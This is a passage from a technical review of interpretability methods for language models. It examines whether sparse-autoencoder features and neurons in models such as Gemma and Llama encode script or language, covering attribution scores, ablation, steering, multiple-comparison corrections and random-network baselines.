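A researcher can't use either average to determine whether a particular candidate feature depends on script. A feature found by searching for Hindi is more likely to depend on Devanagari than a randomly chosen active feature, but the researcher has to compare its activations on both versions of the same sentences to find out whether it does.

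### Testing labels with the same sentences

Researchers can also use controlled versions of a text to test a feature's automatic label. A feature labelled "airport" should fire on a sentence about an airport in any language or script. Karne tested this in the June study using Neuronpedia labels at four layers of Gemma-3-27B.

Each feature had to fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and have a label that a language model classified as describing content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than surface form, such as "Cyrillic characters". At layer 16, 287 features met both requirements, forming 1,072 feature-sentence pairs.

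The miss rate for a version $c$ of the sentences, such as Serbian Cyrillic, is the share of these pairs in which the feature does not fire:

$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{\text{pairs in which the feature is silent on version } c}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

For example, suppose an "airport" feature qualifies for three sentences and a "border" feature for two, which makes five feature-sentence pairs. If, in Serbian Cyrillic, the airport feature fires on only two of its three sentences and the border feature fires on both of its sentences, the miss rate is 1/5, or 20%.

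| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as they missed a rewording in English. At layer 16, they missed Serbian only 1.4 times as often. The gap between the two Serbian scripts also grew with depth and was too small at layer 16 to distinguish from chance. One feature labelled "musical instruments" fired on a sentence about bowing technique in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some features fired on the Cyrillic version but not the Latin, including one for "diseases and conditions" that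 missed only the Latin version.

The choice of features inflates the gap between languages but not the gap between scripts. The script gap appeared within every topic and with labels from a second language model. Karne suggests that features work less well on text that was rare in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public collection, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. Another possible explanation is that Cyrillic words are split into more tokens, about 2.3 per word in Serbian Cyrillic and 2.0 in Serbian Latin. Karne tested whether token counts predict the overlap in features but not whether they predict misses.

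The gap is also weaker evidence about the labels than it first appears. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept even partly. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases, the feature must have fired on the English and Russian for a reason the label doesn't mention, so not firing on the Serbian isn't a failure to recognise the labelled concept. When Karne dropped the requirement that labels describe content, the ratios between the scripts were about the same, so the gap seems to be a property of features in general.

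Measuring a feature only at the last token can also mislead. A feature for musical instruments might fire on the word for a violin bow in the middle of a Cyrillic sentence but be inactive by the full stop, and the study would count that as a miss. Another feature with a similar meaning might also fire in its place. Before concluding that a labelled feature fails in some script, a researcher should check its activation on every token of the sentence, beginning with the word that names the concept.

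## Testing whether a feature affects the output

A feature can fire on exactly the right tokens without affecting the model's output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers first estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, which they can do for thousands of features at once. They then change the features with the largest estimated contributions and check whether the output changes as predicted.

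Both steps need the output expressed as a single number, and the choice of number determines what the test measures. Suppose a model has read the Hindi question "What do fish live in?" and is about to answer पानी (*pānī*, "water"). The difference between its log probabilities for पानी and *paani* reflects the choice of script. The difference between पानी and "water" mixes script with language, and the difference between पानी and आग ("fire") reflects content. If the tokenizer splits these words, the researcher needs to sum the log probabilities of each word's tokens. The first token alone may not distinguish the words, because पानी and आग both begin with the bytes E0 A4.

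### Scores based on gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output number $y$ changes when one activation changes slightly. The simplest score multiplies a feature's activation by its gradient. For feature $i$ at token $t$, it is

$$A_{i,t} = f_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_{i,t}}.$$

This estimates how far $y$ would fall if the feature were set to zero. It assumes that $y$ changes at a constant rate as the feature decreases to zero, which is often false.

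Integrated gradients relaxes that assumption. It starts from a baseline $f'$, such as all features at zero, moves in a straight line to the actual values $f$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,t} = (f_{i,t}-f'_{i,t})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_{i,t}}\big(f'+\alpha(f-f')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $y(f)-y(f')$, the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. The method assumes that the baseline sensibly represents the absence of the features, and that the model's behaviour at points between the baseline and the actual values is meaningful, even though no real text produces those points. To score input tokens instead of features, researchers apply the same formulas to the tokens' embeddings.

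The two methods can disagree completely when either of two features is enough to make a model write Devanagari. Suppose the output is $y = \min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of the two features, and both equal 1.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

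When both features are fully active, a small change in either one doesn't change $y$, so the gradient there is zero. As both features increase from the baseline, $y$ rises until they reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so the average gradient is 0.5.

Even a good score remains an estimate. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, class integrated gradients among the methods that give only correlational evidence.

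### Adding up the scores of split words

Splitting a word into bytes can make it look unimportant when contributions are measured per token. Suppose an English prompt contains "house", which is one token, and the Hindi version contains घर, which the tokenizer splits into six single-byte tokens. If both words contribute 0.30 to the output, the Hindi tokens contribute an average of only 0.05 each.

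| Word | Tokens | Score of each token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| घर | 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A tool that highlights tokens scoring above 0.10 will highlight "house" but not the Hindi word. Averaging the scores of each word's tokens has the same problem, but summing them shows that the two words mattered equally.

Summing byte scores makes sense for integrated gradients, where each score is a share of one total. It also makes sense for layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Le and Li use, which passes the output's score backwards through the model and keeps the total the same at every layer. It fails for scores obtained by removing one token at a time. If losing any single byte destroys घर, each of the six removals lowers the output by 0.30, and the sum of 1.80 counts the same loss six times. Removing all six bytes together avoids this overcounting. Scores also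 have to keep their signs when they are added. Two bytes that score 0.20 and −0.15 contribute 0.05 together, but adding their absolute values gives 0.35.

A feature's scores inside the model also need to be summed over each word before they are compared between layers or languages. In an early layer, the feature's contribution to a word may be spread over six token positions. In a later layer, once the model has combined the tokens into a representation of the word, most of that contribution may be at the last position.

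There seems to be little direct research on how attribution scores change when a tokenizer splits the same word differently. A researcher can get some idea by taking a word that has its own token, passing it to the model whole and then in pieces, and comparing the whole word's score with the sum of the pieces' scores. The model may process the pieces less well, so a gap between the two may not come entirely from the scoring method.

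### Baselines and spaces

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output for the prompt and its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the difference being explained. In this invented example, $y$ measures how strongly the model prefers to answer in Devanagari, and the prompt contains घर.

| Baseline used in place of घर | $y$ with घर | $y$ with the baseline | Difference to explain |
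|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| house | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| *ghar* | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

घर appears to strongly favor an answer in Devanagari when compared with the English word, but it has little effect when compared with the same Hindi word in Latin letters, so most of the effect comes from the word being Hindi. The comparison with zero vectors is the hardest to interpret, because they don't correspond to any text and the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

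The baseline must also have as many tokens as the original, which has six, and *ghar* is unlikely to have that many. Serbian is more convenient because a researcher can split град and *grad* into single letters, which gives four tokens each if the vocabulary has every Cyrillic letter.

Credit assigned to a space means different things at different layers. If the scores are for input tokens, a free-standing space gets credit only for its own presence, perhaps because it marks the end of a word. If they are for activations in a middle layer, the same space may get credit for information about the preceding Hindi words that attention has copied there. A space merged with a lead byte should count towards its word. Free-standing spaces are better reported separately, since adding them to the neighbouring words would hide whether the credit belongs to the letters or the spaces.

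### Four ways to check a score

An intervention changes a unit and lets the model continue from there. For an SAE feature, the safest way is to change only that feature's part of the model's vector:

$$x' = x + (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i,$$

where $f'_i$ is the new value. This keeps everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Qian and Scherrer point out that no change to the features can reach that leftover part, so the reconstruction error limits what an experiment on features can establish.

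| Intervention | What a specific effect supports | How it can break the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: set the unit to zero | The model needs the unit for this output | The unit may never be zero on real text |
| Mean replacement: set it to its average on other text | The model needs what is particular to this text | Averages of many units may form a combination that no text produces |
| Swapping: copy its value from the same sentence in another language or script | The unit carries something that differs between the versions, or, if nothing changes, its values are interchangeable | The tokens may not line up, or the copied value may clash with the rest of the vector |
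| Steering: add to the unit or along a direction | Changing the unit is enough to produce the effect | A large push can cause repetition or a switch to some common language |

The choice between setting a feature to zero and replacing it with its average on other text matters most for neurons, which are often active on all kinds of text. Suppose a neuron averages 6 on Hindi and 5 on everything else. Setting it to zero removes 6, of which only 1 is specific to Hindi, and may damage the model in any language. Replacing it with 5 removes only the difference of 1.

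An ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for an output, while a steering experiment tests whether adding the feature is enough to produce it. When either of two features is enough, removing one may have no effect, even though adding it produces the output. Adding a direction may also make a model write Hindi even if the model doesn't use that direction when it writes Hindi on its own.

### Ablating neurons selected for Hindi and other languages

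The ablations by Verma and colleagues show how hard such results can be to interpret. They changed the sets of neurons from their shuffling and romanisation experiments in every layer at once. They set the neurons in the shuffling sets to zero. When running Hindi text, they set the neurons in the romanisation sets to their average values on English text, and vice versa.

Each figure below is the perplexity after the change divided by the perplexity before it. The figure in brackets is for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

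| Neurons and intervention | Text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with and without shuffling, set to zero | Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) |
| | Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) |
| | English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) |
| | French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) |
| Selected only in native script, replaced | Hindi | 0.31 (0.97) | 7.74 (0.95) |
| | English | 1.50 (0.96) | 0.82 (1.00) |
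| Selected in native and romanised script, replaced | Hindi | 1.05 (0.98) | 1.06 (0.99) |
| | English | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) |

Zeroing the shuffle-stable neurons clearly harmed performance on Hindi in both models, while zeroing random neurons did not. The effect on Chinese was much smaller, and the larger model got no worse at English or French. The paper's conclusion that these neurons are necessary for stable language modelling therefore rests mainly on the Hindi results.

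In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shuffle-stable Hindi neurons gave a ratio of 1.11, compared with 0.95 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.17). Zeroing random neurons had large effects on other languages. For Chinese, one random set cut perplexity to 0.15 times its original value, and another raised it to 3.15 times. The replacement results differ from those in Llama. Replacing the Hindi neurons selected in both scripts gave a ratio of 2.23, compared with 1.04 for random neurons, although the paper describes the effects of such neurons as small.

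### What a perplexity ratio below 1 can mean

Replacing the native-only Hindi neurons lowered perplexity by more than two thirds in the smaller Llama model and raised it almost eightfold in the larger one. Verma and colleagues attribute both changes to language switching. They read the smaller model's outputs and found that many had switched from Hindi to fluent English, which is more predictable for the model. They attribute the rise in the larger model to switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

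Whether switching can explain the fall depends on which text they scored. They used the first 100 FLORES+ sentences in each language, but the paper doesn't specify whether the perplexity is that of those sentences or of the model's own continuations. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. With invented numbers, a switch from Hindi to English would have opposite effects on the two kinds of text:

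| Text scored | Before | After the model switches to English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Hindi sentence | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| The model's own continuation | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

A model that now predicts English should do worse on a fixed Hindi sentence, so language switching can explain the 0.31 only if the researchers scored the model's continuations.

The perplexities are also oddly high. Replacing the native-only English neurons in Llama-3.2-1B multiplied perplexity by 1.498 and added 1,176.9 to it, which implies that the unmodified model had a perplexity of about 2,360 on English. The other English rows imply nearly the same value. Models of this size normally have perplexities in the tens on English news text, and usually lower on text they generated themselves. The calculation may be unusual in some way, and until someone explains it, the sizes of these ratios deserve little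 weight.

The sample outputs are more informative about script. With its shuffle-stable neurons ablated, Llama-3.2-1B wrote the Hindi word किरायेदारों ("tenants") as किरायedarों. The Latin letters in the middle spell the same sounds as the Devanagari they replaced, so the model changed script but kept the language and meaning. Other outputs switched entirely to English. According to Verma and colleagues, ablating random neurons never mixed scripts within a word. But they show selected examples without counting how often each failure occurred, so we don't know how typical किरायedarों is.

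### Removing features of a sparse autoencoder

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* measures changes in the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, on existing text in ten languages, which avoids the uncertainty about which text to score. For each language and layer, the researchers removed the two features with the highest monolinguality scores. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss far more on that language than on the others, though the size of the increase varied greatly between layers.

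They used directional ablation, which is more drastic than setting a feature to zero. With $\hat d$ as the feature's direction scaled to length 1, it removes everything in the vector that lies along that direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d}\cdot x).$$

Directional ablation can change tokens on which the feature isn't active. In the toy SAE with three directions, the token for Devanagari letters inside a word had the vector (3, 0), and the feature for English words, with direction (−0.6, −0.8), was zero there. Setting that feature to zero would change nothing, but directional ablation turns the vector into (1.92, −1.44). An effect on the output may therefore come from other features whose directions aren't perpendicular to the ablated one.

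The other nine languages are a partial control, since they show that the ablation doesn't damage all languages equally. But the study reports no ablation of random features. A fair comparison would ablate random features that are about as active on the target language as the selected ones, because removing a feature that barely fires will do little, whatever it represents.

In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. This would be expected if the features can partly compensate for each other, so testing features one at a time can underestimate their effect. In some layers, removing the French features also had a large effect on Spanish. In six layers, the second French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, so its effect there was not specific to French. Thai, Arabic and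 Korean are each the only language in this set that uses their script, so their results can't separate the effect of script from that of language.

### Steering the output language

The researchers then used the features to control the language of the output. They built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for one language from those for another. They added this vector in three consecutive layers, but only at tokens where the source language's top two features were active. They compared this with the ordinary method, which adds the vector at every token. They used the ordinary method in only one layer because it got worse with more layers.

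The task was to continue a text in a different language, and a language-identification program classified the output. The new method had the higher success rate in 21 of 27 comparisons, and all six exceptions involved Chinese, Arabic or Thai. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 71.9% for Chinese but rose from 86.1% to 89.2% for Japanese. The new method also usually did less harm to the model's predictions in other languages. These results support the claim that the features indicate the language of the text, because the features were useful for deciding when to steer. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the features, since the separate steering vector changed the language.

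The SAE's training text can also limit steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent other languages poorly, so a vector built from their features may activate things correlated with English without isolating the intended language.

*Language Arithmetics* steered neurons directly. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages and tried to force an answer in another language. They compared three methods. The additive method increased the activation of each of the target language's neurons by that neuron's average in the language. The replacement method set the activation to that average. DiffMean added the difference between the target language's average and that of the other 20. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language, using the largest of five neuron sets.

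| Method | Activating the target language | Also silencing the source language |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Silencing the source language helped every method, which suggests that the two sets of neurons compete. Well-resourced languages such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were the easiest to force. But the interventions differed in size. Hindi had the largest set, with 3,199 neurons, while English had only 151, so a comparison with random neurons would need a different number for each language.

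A language classifier identifies the language of an answer but doesn't measure its quality, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not rigorously evaluate fluency. In their examples, the model answered a German "How are you?" sensibly in Japanese, and replied to a Russian "Where are you from?" with the German for "I come from Germany". The second answer is in the right language, but without the model's unsteered answer to compare it with, we can't tell whether the steering also changed the content.

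In their translation and reading tests, activating a language's own neurons usually improved performance in that language, but Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers activated the neurons of almost any language. The paper suggests that some of these neurons have several functions. If activating French neurons also improves performance in Hindi, a gain from activating Hindi neurons is poor evidence that they have a Hindi-specific function.

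With its English neurons silenced, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When the French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons were silenced too, it answered more often in Russian, Arabic or Chinese. The shift could mean that the model had lost the Latin script or had lost those five languages individually. Adding to the test a Latin-script language whose neurons are left intact, such as Turkish, and counting how often the model answers in it would help distinguish these explanations.

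### Activation preference and functional importance

Le and Li argue that a neuron's preference for a language poorly predicts its importance. They scored each MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B by relevance propagation on English, Chinese and Vietnamese text, and selected neurons whose relevance in one language had high kurtosis, meaning it was occasionally far from its average. They silenced these neurons and compared the damage with that from silencing equally large sets selected by LAPE or at random. The figures are percentages of correct answers on a multiple-choice test in each language.

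| Neurons silenced | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, Vietnamese set size | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, Chinese set size | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The LAPE neurons made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the model doesn't need them to answer these questions. But the model only has to choose one of four options, so neurons that control which language or script it writes in could be very important in other tasks and still have no effect here.

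The evidence that CRANE finds language-specific neurons is mixed. Silencing its Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese scores most, but English also lost about half of its score above the 25% expected from guessing, and Chinese lost about two thirds. The method did worse than random selection for Chinese, the only language in the study with a non-Latin script. Silencing its Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points and the Vietnamese score by 3.8, while silencing random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3.1. One possible reason is CRANE's use of kurtosis, which would not pick out a neuron that contributes a steady amount to every Chinese sentence.

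The clearest result comes from the chat version of the same model, where silencing Vietnamese neurons mainly lowered the Vietnamese score. Le and Li used the neurons they had found in the original version, without selecting new ones. The Vietnamese score fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, while English fell only from 47.2% to 44.3% and Chinese from 34.9% to 32.8%.

### Similar features that are not interchangeable

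If a feature stands for something shared by two languages, its values in one language should work in the other. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on reasoning problems. The researchers trained GI-SAE, a type of SAE with an added objective that draws together the features for the same problem in different languages. This made the representations more similar across languages by a standard measure, but the researchers concluded that it did not make them interchangeable. The gap between similarity and interchangeability was widest in models such as Llama, whose languages originally shared few features, and in Gemma, whose languages already shared most of them.

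The researchers also copied activations from the same problem in another language. This was less disruptive than copying activations from a different problem in 86% of the comparisons, and less disruptive than using random values in 93%. There were only 28 comparisons, so these percentages correspond to 12 and 13 out of 14. The test is also easy to pass. Passing it shows that the activations carry some information about the problem, but copying them can still change the answer even if it is less disruptive than copying from a different problem.

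*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found an even larger gap between the number of features selected and the number with confirmed effects. It looked for features involved in translation in Gemma 2 and 3, and counted a feature as transferable only if the same intervention changed behaviour across many languages. Only one of the 22 features that passed a strict selection test had robust causal effects.

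### A minimum test

A causal claim about a script needs measurements that distinguish script, language and content. For the question about fish, an intervention on a Hindi unit could produce any of these answers:

| Answer | Script | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| पानी | same | same | same |
| *paani* | changed | same | same |
| पाणी (Marathi, "water") | same | changed | same |
| water | changed | changed | same |
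| आग ("fire") | same | same | changed |

Perplexity on the expected answer, पानी, could rise in every case except the first, so it can't show which of these has happened. Only the second answer is what we would expect if the model lost the Devanagari script and nothing else. When Gurgurov and colleagues added a direction for Latin script, a model did behave this way, giving Hindi answers in Latin letters.

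The same intervention then has to be run on other texts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends first identifying what varies, whether that is language, script, tense or meaning, and finally checking whether a matched feature has the predicted effect across languages. For an ablation, the predictions are as follows, provided that the unmodified model answers each prompt in the prompt's own language and script:

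| Prompt | Devanagari unit | Hindi unit | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | script changes | language changes | errors of all kinds |
| Marathi in Devanagari | script changes | no effect | errors of all kinds |
| Hindi in Latin letters | no effect | language changes | errors of all kinds |
| Russian | no effect | no effect | errors of all kinds |

Removing random units should have little effect on any of these prompts. The random units need to match the candidate in number and layer, and be about as active on the prompts. Otherwise, removing the candidate may have a larger effect only because it takes out more units or more activity.

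The script of the output is easy to measure if one counts only letters, but the language is harder to identify. A classifier trained mainly on Hindi in Devanagari may not recognise *paani* as Hindi, and would then mistake a change of script for a change of language. Testing it first on ordinary romanised Hindi shows whether it is reliable. For content, questions with short answers work well because a bilingual reader can list every acceptable form in advance, so that पानी, *paani*, पाणी and "water" all count as correct.

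## Ruling out chance and unsuitable baselines

A search that scores every feature in an SAE will produce some convincing candidates even if no feature is related to a script. Some look convincing because of random variation in the sample, and measuring them again on new text can identify them. Others look convincing because the comparison was too easy. Text in different scripts consists of different tokens, so even a model that has learned nothing may process Hebrew and English differently. Ruling this out requires a baseline that has access to the tokens.

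### How many features pass by chance

An SAE for Llama-3-8B can have 131,072 features. If a feature unrelated to Hindi has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the selection rule, about 13 such features will pass. Repeating the search in all 32 layers gives about 420 unrelated features.

Features that rarely fire are the most likely to look selective by chance. Suppose half the tokens in a sample are Hindi, and a feature that is equally likely to fire on any token fires only five times. The probability that all five tokens are Hindi is 1/32. Among 10,000 such features, about 310 would seem to fire only on Hindi and would have the lowest possible LAPE. A frequency threshold like the one Tang and colleagues used removes them.

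The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive among the 131,072 features to at most 5%, each feature needs a p-value of at most 0.05/131,072, or about 1 in 2.6 million.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, with no correction for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper describes a similar result for a version of BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated many summary measures of each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were statistically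 significant at the 5% level.

### Choosing on one text and measuring on another

The score that gets a feature selected is too high on average, because selection favours features whose random errors raised their scores. Suppose none of the 131,072 features prefers Hindi and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The highest score will usually be more than four standard deviations above the mean, but the same feature's expected score on new text is just the mean. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this kind of circular analysis also gave neuroscientists spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

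A researcher should therefore choose the candidates and all cut-offs on one text, then report the scores from another. This also makes the correction much less strict. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.05/20, or 1 in 400, on the second text.

The second text should come from a different source and cover different topics. The next table shows why with an example, a search that compared Hindi cricket reports with English software manuals.

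| What the feature responds to | Text used for selection | More text from the same two sources | Hindi and English recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing consistent | passes | fails | fails |
| Cricket | passes | passes | fails |
| Devanagari letters | passes | passes | passes |

Splitting one collection at random into two halves removes only the feature in the top row.

### Why documents matter more than tokens

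Ten Hindi articles of 1,000 tokens each contain 10,000 tokens, but these are not 10,000 independent observations. An article keeps returning to the same names and subject, and attention carries earlier text into each later vector. A feature that fires on one token of an article is therefore more likely to fire on others. If $n$ tokens come from documents of $m$ tokens each, and the correlation between tokens in the same document is $\rho$, they are worth roughly

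$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 tokens are worth about 99. A test that treats them as independent will make the uncertainty look about ten times smaller than it is.

One solution is a permutation test on whole documents. The researcher shuffles the language labels among the documents many times and counts how often the shuffled labels separate the feature's activations as well as the real ones do. With ten Hindi and ten English documents, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels, so the probability of a perfect separation by chance is 1 in 184,756. A search over all features needs a probability of 1 in 2.6 million. Longer documents would not help reach that threshold, but twelve documents per language would be just enough. A test of 20 candidates on new text needs only six per language, though more documents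 would cover more topics.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

These corrections deal with chance, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns of harder cases, in which an effect is much larger than expected by chance but no larger than the same analysis produces on a network with random weights.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case for SAEs. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title attributes the result to the metrics, and the revised text states that SAEs may still capture things in trained models that random ones lack.

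The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Before training | All weights |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with each weight matrix keeping its trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions |
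| Control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

Llama-3.1-70B wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used each label to judge whether the feature fired on the marked tokens. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and perfect judgement scores 1.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where the researchers tried it. With a sample of only 100 features, the researchers could have missed modest differences.

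The control explains much of the result. Labels work in a random model as long as each token always has the same vector, because the SAE can then learn features for single tokens, which are easy to describe. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature in layer 16 fired on "Fest" in "Comic Fest". Its label mentions parts of proper nouns, surnames and words "of foreign origin", so someone who read only the label might mistake the feature for a language feature.

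To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in random models. The interpretability scores did not show this difference.

Earlier results vary. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces, aren't necessarily rare, whereas most words are. They also cite Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where the scores did differ between the trained and random versions, though the random one had the higher median.

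### Why an untrained model could separate scripts

The following example is an inference from how these models work, not a result of those experiments. Suppose a tokenizer splits every Hebrew letter into two bytes. The lead byte D7 then makes up nearly half the tokens in Hebrew text and hardly ever occurs elsewhere. An untrained model gives D7 the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. That feature would fire on nearly half of all Hebrew tokens and almost nothing else, so it would have a LAPE near zero and pass the frequency filter that Andrylie and colleagues used.

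The result should differ if the vocabulary contains many whole Hebrew words. In an untrained model, the vectors for these words have nothing in common, so the SAE would need a separate feature for each. Each feature would be specific to Hebrew, but most would fire too rarely to pass the filter. Untrained models should therefore produce the most convincing script features for the scripts that a tokenizer splits most heavily.

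Even a script-specific feature that is active on spaces may not require a trained language model. Attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into each vector, so the vector for a space after Hebrew text will differ from the vector for a space after English text. It is not known whether this difference is large enough for an SAE to learn a feature for it, but an experiment could settle the question.

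### Two baselines that a script feature should beat

The cheaper baseline is a lookup table. It lists the feature's average activation on each token in one text and uses that average as a prediction for every occurrence of the token in another text. If $f_t$ is the activation at position $t$, $\hat{f}_t$ the table's prediction and $\bar{f}$ the overall average, the share of the variation that the table explains is

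$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (f_t-\hat{f}_t)^2}{\sum_t (f_t-\bar{f})^2}.$$

The next table compares two invented features in four equally common situations. One feature responds to the byte D7, and the other also responds to spaces in Hebrew text.

| Situation | Byte feature | Prediction | Context feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D7 in Hebrew text | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Space after Hebrew text | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
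| Space after English text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| English word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Variation explained** | | 100% | | 50% |

The table predicts the byte feature perfectly, so "fires on D7" describes that feature completely. The table can't predict the context feature at spaces, because it has only one entry for the space token. Many real features may resemble the byte feature, since single tokens activated most of the features in *Tokenized SAEs*.

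A feature can also outperform the table on tokens that the table leaves out. A researcher can build the table from half of the Hebrew tokens in the vocabulary and check whether the feature also fires on the other half. If it does, the feature depends on the context or on something the tokens have in common inside the model.

The more compute-intensive baseline is to repeat the whole search on an untrained model. The architecture, tokenizer, texts, SAE settings and selection rule should stay the same. A search for neurons needs no SAE, so its baseline takes little more compute than running the texts a second time. Ablating matched random units can't replace the untrained baseline, because those units belong to the trained model.

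Which weights to randomise depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights shows what tokenization and architecture can produce alone. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest adds whatever training has stored about each token, such as a direction common to all Devanagari tokens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes re-randomising one block of layers at a time and using checkpoints from partway through training.

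If the trained model yields 40 Hindi features and the untrained one yields 35, the count is poor evidence that training created Hindi features. The trained model's features might still be better individually, for example by firing on new tokens. Comparing the two groups' scores on new text would test this.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Comparison with an untrained model tests whether the language model's training matters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the SAE's training instead. They left the language models unchanged but fixed the SAE's encoder or its feature directions at random values. In a third variant, the directions could change slightly from their random values during training.

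| Test on Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The concept test is directly relevant to script features because one of its five kinds of task is identifying the language of a text. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high scores to the number of features, since among tens of thousands, some will match a concept by chance.

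The conclusion that random SAEs "match" trained ones is somewhat too strong. The table shows the more successful baselines, and others did worse. In 30 comparisons across two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at recognising concepts in 21 and at changing facts in 20. It reconstructed the model's activations better in all 30. An SAE with random directions also still has a trained encoder, so chance alone doesn't produce its results.

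The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features occurred much more often than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If real models behave similarly, an SAE trained mostly on English text may miss features for rarer scripts even when its reconstruction looks good.

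### How often features recur with another seed

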